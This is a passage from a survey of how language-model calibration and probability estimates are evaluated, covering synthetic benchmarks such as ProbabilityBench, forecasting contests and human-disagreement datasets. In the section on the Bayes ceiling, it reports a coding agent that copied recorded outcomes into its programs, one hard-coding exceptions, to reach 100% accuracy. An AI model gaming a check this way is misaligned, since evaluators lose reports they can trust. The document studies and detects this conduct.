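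In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) compared a pure Brier reward with their own alternative. For the alternative, they drew several answers to each training question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. They used questions with known answers to convert this measure into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability, in effect training its stated uncertainty to agree with the uncertainty in its samples.

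| Method | ECE on trivia and search questions (%) | ECE on school maths, not used in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0 | 32.2 |
| With reasoning before the number | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| Brier reward | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Reward based on varied answers | 7.2 | 3.2 |

The Brier reward more than halved the error on the kinds of question used in training, but did not improve calibration on maths. The alternative reduced both errors, and on the trivia and search questions it raised AUC from 0.52 to 0.82, a large gain for one small model. However, the model learned to state the chance that its own answer was wrong, and every question had a settled answer. The results therefore don't show whether it would state 0.6 for an outcome that happens 60% of the time.

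*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) studies sampling instead. Each prompt names a mathematical distribution and its parameters and asks for one random number. Tuned models tend to repeat a few numbers, as one would expect from a model that always gives its best answer. The researchers trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others. One version of the training used the correct probability of every possible next token as the target, and the other used only numbers drawn at random from the distribution.

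Both versions worked about equally well. The researchers drew 1,000 numbers per prompt and measured their average distance from where the right distribution would put them. For the typical model, training cut this error to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Training also made replies more varied on requests such as naming a random city. On 102 such prompts, the first version raised the share of distinct replies from Qwen3-14B from 11% to 49%. Arithmetic reasoning tended to get worse, and a combined score for general ability fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

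These results are good evidence that later training can stop a model from putting nearly all the probability on one answer. They don't show that a model can work out the right probability itself, because each training prompt specified the distribution. A model could learn to answer "yes" 60% of the time on request and still be unable to estimate what share of 50-year-old men earn more than $50,000.

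## Can a benchmark be built whose true probabilities are known?

Census records give one outcome per person, so an evaluator can check a model's scores only as averages over groups. Researchers who invent the cases can know the right probability for each one. They can state the chances in the prompt, or generate cases from a hidden rule and calculate the chances from it.

### Marbles in a bag

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, took the first approach. In one of their prompts, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour he draws. The chance of red is 99/197, or 50.3%. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

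They built three datasets from templates like this one:

| Dataset | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 165,000 | The colour of a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue |
| Word problems | 33,600 | The species of a tree that lightning strikes in a grove of 17 spruce and 99 cedar |
| Distributions | 4,500 | A number drawn evenly from 2 up to but not including 5 |

They measured errors by the Wasserstein distance, which is how much change is needed to turn one distribution into another. In their worked example, it equals the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. For two colours whose probabilities add up to 1, that is √2 times the error in either probability. GPT-4o's average distance of 0.40 on the colours dataset therefore means an average error of about 28 percentage points.

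The table compares some of the 12 tuned models with simple forecasters. Lower is better.

| Forecaster | Colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likelier option 70% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Picks a random probability between 27% and 73% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Always gives the likelier option 100% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
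| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Always gives the first option 100% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The forecaster who always says 70% beat every model on both datasets. 70% happens to suit these pairs of numbers, but the random forecaster, which had no such advantage, also beat every model. Some of the OpenAI models' error on word problems arose because they put much of their probability on words other than the two options.

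A second measure, relative entropy, shows the direction of the error. Lovering and colleagues define it as the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of the correct one, so a negative value means the model is too certain. All 12 tuned models had negative averages on both datasets in the table, and GPT-4o's average on colours was −0.61 bits. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. On average, the tuned versions of the open models had 0.50 bits less entropy than the base versions on colours and 1.19 bits less on distributions.

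The models also responded to details that should not matter. When a prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. With 51 purple and 98 white items, it gave purple a probability of 99.8%, although the correct probability was 34%. When white came first, the model tended to choose whichever colour had the higher number.

### Should the next token match the stated chance?

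Lovering and colleagues call it a normative assumption that a model's next-token probabilities should match the chances in the prompt. One can question that assumption for both base and tuned models.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training calibrates a base model on the event "this token comes next", which differs from a statement being true. In the marble example, the training target is the share of such stories in which the author wrote "red". Authors don't choose endings by drawing marbles, so a perfect predictor of text might not give 50.2%.

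The objection for tuned models is that "red" is the best single guess, even if it is only slightly more likely. The researchers partly addressed this in their instructions to these models. One of their prompts begins by describing the model as "a perfectly calibrated language model" whose token probabilities correspond to the values in the text. A model that ignored this and gave its best guess would have behaved like the forecaster who gives the more likely option 100%, but every model scored worse than that forecaster on word problems. Giving the best guess also can't explain why GPT-4o mini chose purple when white was nearly twice as common.

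The test therefore reveals real faults, but they are faults in carrying out an instruction about probabilities.

### Newer models

Later studies, which mostly ask for one random draw at a time, found the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 stated distributions. They made 1,000 separate requests for each distribution and checked whether the results could plausibly have come from it. Ten of the 11 models failed all 15 tests. When asked to draw from a yes-or-no distribution with a 0.7 chance of one result, five models had errors about as large as if they had always given the more likely result.

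Models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, where they could see their earlier numbers and compensate. The best model then passed 40% of the tests, though the median was only 7%.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. Training after the base model stage seems to contribute to this skew. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, OLMo3-7B-Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%.

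Gu and colleagues found that the larger models could not supply randomness themselves but could convert a random number between 0 and 1, given in the prompt, into a correct draw from the requested distribution.

Asking for a description also works much better than asking for draws. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a 70/30 distribution over two answers. It chose the likelier answer in all 200 draws, but when asked to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. The mean error across five distributions was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for every method of asking for single draws. (This error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.)

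Jang and colleagues also compared three open models with their base versions. Tuning raised the mean error from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.54. The one clear exception was that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched the 70/30 distribution to within two points.

They interpret the good descriptions as evidence that the models know the distribution. But when the prompt states the distribution, a model may need to do little more than copy the numbers to describe it well. A test of whether a model can estimate a probability must not give the model that probability.

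### How to calculate a probability that the prompt withholds

Dai and colleagues built *ProbabilityBench* to do this. It has three invented worlds: peer review, credit risk and covert information transfer. In each, a computer program first draws a complete state Z, which includes everything that affects the outcome. A fixed rule g turns the state into an outcome, and another fixed rule v selects the facts that appear in a short memo. Many states produce the same memo, and some of them lead to different outcomes. The true probability for a memo with facts x is

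P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(g(Z) = 1 and v(Z) = x) / P(v(Z) = x).

The denominator adds up the probabilities of all the states that produce the memo, and the numerator includes only those with a positive outcome.

In the peer-review world, each paper has eight qualities, and each quality has a level of 0, 1 or 2. The weights depend on whether the paper is theoretical, empirical or applied. Here is how the rule scores a theoretical paper that Dai and colleagues print as an example:

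| Quality | Assessment in the memo | Level | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Modest changes to existing techniques | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Significance | Narrow interest | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Technical validity | Sound | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Supporting evidence | 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Comparison with earlier work | Partly developed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Robustness | Holds under some changes of assumption | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
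| Reproducibility | Partial | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The paper's total score is 12.0. Certain pairs of top levels earn a bonus of 0.6, but this paper has neither pair. The program then adds a hidden adjustment R, representing differences between reviewing committees. R is 0 with probability 0.72, +1 with probability 0.09, +2 with 0.03, +3 with 0.015, +4 with 0.004 and +5 with 0.001. Each negative value has the same probability as the matching positive value. The committee accepts a paper with no serious validity flaw if its score plus R is at least 11.5.

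A paper with a score of 12 is accepted unless R is negative, so its chance of acceptance is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. A paper with a score of 11 needs a positive R, so its chance is 0.14. The chance is 0.95 for a score of 13 and 0.05 for a score of 10.

With all eight qualities in the memo, no paper has a chance between 0.14 and 0.86. Intermediate chances arise when the memo omits a quality. Suppose the example paper had a limited concern about its validity, which would lower its score to 10.0 and its chance to 0.05. If the memo also left out novelty, a reader would have to allow for all three levels, which have probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 and would bring the score to 10.0, 11.7 or 13.4. The chance of acceptance given the memo would then be

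0.48 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.49.

Dai and colleagues use three settings that hide progressively more information. For peer review, Bayes accuracy (the best possible expected accuracy) falls from 96.6% when every quality is visible to 90.9% when novelty is hidden, and to 89.1% when both novelty and validity are hidden.

The memos also contain eight irrelevant facts, such as the number of pages. The program always uses the same phrase for the same fact so that the calculated probability applies to the text. A reader can therefore recover every visible fact from the wording but can't learn anything from it about the hidden factors.

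### Sixteen models against the exact probabilities

Models can't work out the rule from one memo, so Dai and colleagues gave each model 25 other memos with their outcomes. Using the middle setting, they then asked for the probability of the positive outcome in up to 900 new cases per world and used KL divergence to compare the answers with the true probabilities.

Eight of the 16 models were ordinary language models, and the other eight were decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models were much cheaper and often offered the best probabilities for their price. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between leading models were statistically significant.

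They also limited every reported probability to the range 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring, since a wrong report of 0 or 1 would make the divergence infinite. This changed 1,149 of 42,300 reports, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the published scores understate the error in that model's most extreme answers.

More examples didn't always help. In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues gave 0, 10, 25 or 50 examples to Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, and to GPT-5.6 Luna. In peer review, going from 0 to 50 examples lowered Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models improved in credit risk.

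About 24% of papers in this world are accepted, and a forecaster who gave every paper that probability would have a divergence of about 0.36, calculated from the benchmark's published entropy. With no examples, Luna did much better than this forecaster, but with 50 it did worse, even though the examples would have given it a rough idea of the acceptance rate.

### Perfect accuracy and the Bayes ceiling

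Dai and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna, working as a coding agent, study 50 examples and write a program to predict 500 new outcomes. In one version, they gave the agent a file of the 500 recorded outcomes and told it to maximise accuracy on them. Many of the resulting programs looked up the answers and reached 100% accuracy.

One can test whether such a program predicts well by measuring its expected accuracy, the average true probability of the answers it gives, instead of its accuracy on the recorded outcomes. Suppose a group of papers each have a 0.86 chance of acceptance, and the committee rejects 14% of them. A program that copies the record will answer "reject" for those 14%. Each of these answers matches the record but has only a 0.14 chance of being right for a paper with that description. Copying therefore has an expected accuracy of 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76 on these papers, while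 always answering "accept" has an expected accuracy of 0.86.

One program in the credit-risk world matched all 500 recorded outcomes, but its expected accuracy was 96.1%, below the Bayes accuracy of 97.5%. A predictor without access to the outcomes had less than one chance in 300,000 of getting all 500 right. On real records, nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy, so a score of 100% could mean that the cases were easy to predict.

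An evaluator can sometimes also detect copying by deleting the file of outcomes. When the researchers did so, this program's accuracy fell to 83.8%. But deleting the file made no difference to a program for the covert-transfer world, because it had copied 11 exceptions into its own code. That program also had perfect accuracy on the recorded outcomes, although its expected accuracy was 96.2% and the ceiling was 98.2%. Its recorded accuracy reveals the copying because it exceeds the ceiling by more than luck can explain. An expected accuracy below the ceiling isn't suspicious by itself, since programs that don't copy also make mistakes.

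### Testing the methods that evaluators use on real data

When researchers don't know the Bayes accuracy of a real dataset, they may estimate it by checking how often very similar cases have different outcomes. Dai and colleagues tried two such methods on their invented worlds. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range for Bayes accuracy often lay entirely below the true value. Few cases had a close match, so some of the differences in outcome came from differences in the visible facts rather than from chance. A researcher who relied on these estimates would underestimate how much improvement was possible.

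The multicalibration error estimates for the true probabilities covered 53 groups of papers and 45 groups of companies, as well as the whole population. They were positive at every sample size, though they shrank as the samples grew. A small positive error on a real dataset therefore does not prove that a model is miscalibrated for some group.

Another method collects several outcomes for the same description and estimates its probability as the share of positives. This can mislead when there are few outcomes. If every case has a true probability of one half and two recorded outcomes, a quarter of the cases will have no positives and another quarter will have only positives, so half the cases will look certain even though none are. In the experiments, a model could fit the observed shares well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. Recording more outcomes per case narrowed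 the gap.

### Benchmarks with a known answer or a known ceiling

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented cases, but most of its questions have one right answer. In one task, the model reads a customer's complaint and a rule for scoring its priority. The score starts at 0, 1 or 2, depending on urgency, and gains a point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. The rule gives a definite answer, so the right probability for that answer is 1.

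TypedBench corrects calibration error for small samples. Sharma and colleagues simulate the expected calibration error that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance if it reported the same confidences, then divide the tested model's error by this baseline. Jev's error on priorities was 2.2 times the baseline, and Jev was underconfident. Its accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% when they reworded the rule without changing its meaning.

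In a variation that comes closer to testing outcome uncertainty, the researchers deleted the customer's account type, which left two possible priorities. Jev still gave its top answer an average probability of 0.89. Sharma and colleagues say a calibrated model should divide its probability between the two. But the question doesn't include how common gold and enterprise accounts are, so it doesn't determine an exact probability for either priority.

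*CapBencher* (Ishida and colleagues, 2026) sets a known limit on the score a model can expect without having seen the answer key. According to Dai and colleagues, it takes questions with several valid answers and randomly records one of them as the key. If each question has two valid answers that are equally likely to become the key, a model that hasn't seen the key can't expect to score above 50%. A much higher score suggests that the answers leaked into its training. Because only the choice of key is random, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can estimate how often something happens in the world.

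### Exact targets in an invented world

The main advantage of ProbabilityBench is that an evaluator can measure the error in a single probability, which the census test doesn't allow for any one person. If a model reports 0.99 for the example paper, that probability is 0.13 too high, and the evaluator needs no further outcomes to establish this.

But 0.86 is correct only under the invented rule. Real committees don't use these weights, and a model with accurate information about peer review could reasonably give another figure. If the model is given no examples, the score partly measures how closely its assumptions about real reviewing happen to match the program.

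Examples reduce this problem but don't remove it. In peer review, fifty examples are expected to cover only about 4% of the possible combinations of qualities, weighted by how common the combinations are, even when the memo hides two qualities. No forecaster could learn the whole rule from so few examples, so none could reach a divergence of zero, and nobody has calculated the best achievable value. A high divergence may therefore reflect model uncertainty (too little information about the rule) as well as poor handling of outcome uncertainty. Comparisons between models are safer because all the models saw the same examples.

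The memos are also much simpler than real documents. Each is a series of fixed phrases that already contain judgements such as "sound", so the model doesn't have to read a paper and decide whether its argument works. Dai and colleagues suggest using language models to write more natural memos, but the text would still have to preserve every visible fact and reveal nothing else about the outcome.

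It is unclear how well results from invented cases carry over to real ones. Even within ProbabilityBench, the best model in peer review was not the best in credit risk, and extra examples helped Luna in one and hurt it in the other. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) notes a similar conflict about Jev, which was well calibrated on 37 datasets in another group's tests but underconfident on TypedBench. Those tests differ in their questions as well as in how their cases were made, so the conflict may not be due to invented cases. Still, a model's score on invented cases is weak evidence about its probabilities for real loans or papers until someone checks those probabilities against real outcomes.

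## Can forecasts, estimates and human disagreement supply the test?

In an invented world the right probabilities are exact, but a model's score there may not carry over to real cases. Researchers have also used real-world questions with uncertain answers, asking models to predict future events, estimate unpublished statistics, or match how a group of people divided over a question.

### Events that have not happened yet

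*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. The benchmark splits an event such as the American basketball championship into yes-or-no questions, one for each team. A model gives a probability for each question, and the evaluators score that probability when the result is known.

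They ask for probabilities because future events are random, and they criticise several earlier forecasting benchmarks for scoring only accuracy.

Forecasting also protects a benchmark from leaks. The answer does not exist yet when the model submits its forecast, so it can't be in the training data or on a web page. This protection ends when the event is decided. Researchers who don't want to wait can use questions that are already settled, but they must leave out any that the model might have read about. KalshiBench, the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), uses only market questions that were settled after every tested model's training data ended, which greatly reduces the number of usable questions.

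However, each event happens only once, so its result can't show whether the forecast was right. The census test has the same problem with individuals, but it covers 160,000 of them, while forecasting tournaments often have a few hundred questions or fewer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a good deal of random noise would still beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

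Splitting events into many questions doesn't solve this. Prophet Arena's first results cover 72,136 yes-or-no questions but only 1,367 events, and the questions within an event often depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about basketball gives each of 30 teams a 1/30 chance of winning the championship. Exactly one team wins, so the forecaster gets an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and a Brier score of only 0.03. An evaluator therefore has to compare a forecaster's score with a simple baseline's score on the same questions.

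### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of language models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program writes the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The human baseline is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

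In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

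"Indistinguishable" means the data could not show a difference. The test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common even if the two were equally accurate. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

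These results also come from whole systems, so a high rank doesn't show that any single model assigns good probabilities by itself. Cassi's system writes smaller questions, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

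### What a score on market questions measures

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's published data to work out how much of a score this price accounts for.

To adjust for difficulty, the benchmark takes the forecaster's squared error on each market question and subtracts the squared error of the market price. If the true chance is p, the forecaster reports q and the market price is m, the expected result is

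(q − p)² − (m − p)².

The uncertainty of the event itself cancels, so a negative result means that the forecaster was closer to the truth than the market.

ForecastBench then converts this result to its Brier Index. On that scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index (%) |
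|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The simple models got most of their score from the price, and would have scored higher by just copying it. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the useful comparison is with 70.9 rather than 50.

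Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market, and 442 of them did significantly worse. The article's opening paragraph describes this as doing worse than "the price they were handed", but the calculation uses a more accurate price from ten days later. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat this later price when tested individually, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had already singled them out. That argument is convincing for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard.

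About half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Traders considered those questions nearly settled, so the questions hardly test whether a model can tell a 50% chance from a 70% chance.

### FutureEval

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds regular tournaments under the name FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

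100 · log(AI team's probability for what happened / human team's probability for what happened).

This is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log losses. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team's average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. An average of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. At −0.26, the shortfall is about 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten human professionals still finished above every bot. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse than the AI team, scoring −12.08.

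### Is good forecasting also good calibration?

ForecastBench and FutureEval rank forecasters by scores that combine calibration with resolution, so an AI system could match superforecasters' scores and still be less well calibrated than they are.

The separate evidence on calibration is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions. It compares this with typical superforecaster figures (a Brier score of 0.15 to 0.20 and an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05) and concludes that language models are weak at quantifying uncertainty in particular. But the human figures come from other questions, which may have been easier. The model's score is also hard to judge without a baseline. If a third of the questions had turned out "yes", a forecaster who said 33% every time would have scored 0.222, slightly better than the model.

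Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found small calibration errors for many models in Prophet Arena. But the models received recent news and current market prices, and a model whose forecasts stay close to well-calibrated prices will be well calibrated too. A fairer test of a model's own judgement would withhold the price and report calibration separately for questions on which the market was undecided.

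### Statistics that nobody has published

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait for events by asking about the present. It takes a public dataset, picks up to three conditions at random, and calculates an average for the people or companies that meet them, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. These averages are easy to calculate from the dataset but unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

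The benchmark has 178 of these statistics, with 74 from a US health survey, 61 from PitchBook's records of company finance and 43 from job listings on Glassdoor. For each one, the model writes a probability distribution for the true value, such as a bell curve with a stated centre and width. Statisticians call this a prior because it expresses what someone believes before seeing the data.

The main score for the whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the probability the model gives to the true value being at most x, and the true value turns out to be y, then

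CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "Is the value at most x?", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. Lower is better.

A smaller standard deviation improves the score only when the estimate is close to the true value. Suppose two models both estimate an average weight of 80 kg, the first with a standard deviation of 2 kg and the second with 10 kg. If the true average is 81 kg, the first model scores 0.7 and the second 2.4, where lower is better. If the true average is 90 kg, the first scores 8.9 and the second 6.0.

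Renda and colleagues compared the models' errors with those of a statistician who averages data from a few randomly chosen people or companies. They conclude that priors from the six models they evaluated are as accurate as an average of about five such samples. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, an average of five people is typically wrong by about 7 kg, so the models' knowledge is useful but rough.

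The figure of five does not show the large differences between subjects. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the average of a random sample.

| Source of the statistics | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Job listings | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

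By this measure, the model's estimates were worth between 10 and 20 samples on health and fewer than five on jobs. In company finance, they beat the statistician's about half the time however many companies the statistician saw, possibly because a few enormous companies make sample averages unreliable. Combining the model's prior with five samples gave a better estimate than the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

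The models were less good at judging their own errors. A model with sensible uncertainty should give wider distributions where its estimates are worse. The models did this reasonably well for health, but not reliably for company finance or jobs. On company finance, they were consistently more confident but less accurate than the five-sample statistician. They also tended to guess too high, so more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions. Changing the temperature, the instructions or the way of asking made little difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

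Each of these statistics has a settled value that anyone with the data can calculate. The width of a model's distribution should therefore reflect only its uncertainty about that value, and the prompt includes an instruction to leave out variation between individuals. A model could put nearly all its probability close to 90 kg for the average weight of diabetic adults and also predict that individuals differ by 20 kg or more. The benchmark scores only the estimate of the average.

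Still, OpenEstimate tests knowledge closely related to what a risk score requires. Giving the right probability that a 50-year-old man earns more than $50,000 requires knowing what share of such men do, and that share is a statistic of this kind. OpenEstimate can show whether a model knows such figures and knows how sure to be of them, but not whether it would use the figure as its probability when asked about one man.

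### When people disagree

People disagree on some questions even when they all have the same information. In natural language inference, a standard task in language research, an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. If the first sentence is "A man is holding a guitar on a stage" and the second is "The man is about to play a song", some annotators will choose "true" and others "neither".

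Most datasets keep only the majority answer, which leaves each item with one right label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal built ChaosNLI in 2020 to preserve disagreement among annotators. They collected 100 labels for each of about 4,600 items. If 55 people choose "true", 40 "neither" and 5 "false", the target is 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. An evaluator can measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities.

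Unlike an election or a basketball season, each item has many observed outcomes. With 100 labels, the standard error of an answer's share is at most five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a model that gives 99% to an answer 55% of people chose, but not to distinguish 55% from 60%.

The models that Nie and colleagues tested had nearly perfect accuracy on items where people agreed, but did little better than guessing on items where people were divided. The models also failed to reproduce the spread of human labels. In 2023, Lee, An and Thorne repeated the comparison with larger instruction-tuned models, estimating each model's distribution from repeated answers and from token probabilities. They found that the models still did not capture the disagreement. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so their results are poor evidence about current models.

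The label shares depend on the annotators and their instructions. If the instructions say that "true" means "certainly true", fewer people will choose it for the guitar example than if "true" means "probably true". People with other backgrounds may read a sentence differently, and some annotators make mistakes. Suppose everyone who reads an item carefully would choose "true", but 10% of annotators click one of the three labels at random. The expected shares are then about 93%, 3% and 3%, and a model that matches them has learned to predict careless clicking.

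The wording of the prompt therefore matters, as it did in the census test. "Does the first sentence make the second true?" calls for the model's own answer, and a near-certain reply may reflect only which answer the model ranks highest. "What share of annotators would choose each label?" has a definite target once the prompt describes the annotators and their instructions. A randomly chosen annotator's answer is then uncertain in the same sense as the man's income, because the description doesn't determine it. The uncertainty comes from not knowing which annotator was chosen, and each annotator may be quite sure of their own answer.

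### Missing knowledge, several answers or an unclear question

A model's answers can also vary for reasons that call for different responses. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a dataset to separate three of them. It has 539 triplets, each made of three questions on the same topic:

- A question with one right answer, such as which football club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup (Juventus). Uncertainty here reflects missing knowledge.
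- A question with several right answers, of which the model needs to give only one. An example is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- A question that leaves out something essential, such as which club was the first to win "all three of those tournaments".

If a model lacks the knowledge, it should look up the answer or decline. If several answers are right, it can give any of them, and if the question is unclear, it should ask what the person means.

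The researchers started from questions in MAQA, the collection that Tomov and colleagues later adapted into MAQA\*. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote the questions, and people checked them. The unclear questions needed the most work because the model tended to remove too much or too little. Of 592 drafts, the checkers accepted 348 unchanged, edited 218 and rejected 26.

Three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters then answered the questions. They were right on 65% to 69% of the questions with one answer and 71% to 77% of those with several. They almost never asked for clarification when a question was unclear. Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.5% of the time, Qwen 2.5 14B 0.7% and Gemma 3 12B never. The prompt's instruction to provide only a short answer must have made them less likely to ask, so these rates may understate their ability to do so.

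Goloburda and colleagues also tested 20 ways of measuring uncertainty, including token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers and stated confidence. For each method, they discarded the answers it rated most uncertain, up to 75% of all answers, and measured how much this improved the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the method ranked the answers in the ideal order for discarding, and 0 means its ranking was no better than discarding at random. The table gives the best method's score in each case.

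| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Several right answers | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| All three kinds mixed | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Every model had its best result on questions with one right answer, although the drop for Qwen was slight. The table makes the methods look better than they would be in practice, because the best method changes from cell to cell and a developer would have to choose one in advance. For Llama, the method that did best on questions with one right answer scored 0.74 on those questions but 0.53 on questions with several. Stated confidence worked well for Qwen when unclear questions were included, but was among the weaker methods for questions with several right answers.

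The losses are smaller than those on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, where common methods came close to random guessing. Tomov and colleagues tested whether a method could detect how far a model's distribution was from the frequencies in Wikipedia, while Goloburda and colleagues tested only whether it could detect wrong answers. In the second test, a model that names either faction in the Civil War is right, however often it names each one.

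For the same reason, the triplets don't test whether a model can give the right probability for an uncertain outcome. No fact about the world makes one faction the right answer 60% of the time. The dataset is still useful because it shows that a developer can't use a single uncertainty score to decide whether the model should search, answer or ask.

### Comparing the designs

Only repeated human labels let an evaluator estimate the right probabilities for a single real case, but those probabilities describe annotators. Forecasting covers the kinds of events people usually want probabilities for, but evaluators can check a model's forecasts only over many unrelated events.

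| Design | Source of the target | Outcomes per case | Risk of leakage | Uncertainty tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (ForecastBench, FutureEval, Prophet Arena) | What happens later | One | Very low until the event is decided, but a market price in the prompt supplies other people's forecast | Outcome uncertainty, together with model uncertainty about the chances |
| Estimation (OpenEstimate) | An average calculated from real records | One settled value | Fairly low, because the conditions are random, though the records are public | Model uncertainty |
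| Repeated human labels (ChaosNLI) | The share of annotators who chose each label | About 100 | High once the labels are public | Outcome uncertainty about a random annotator's answer |
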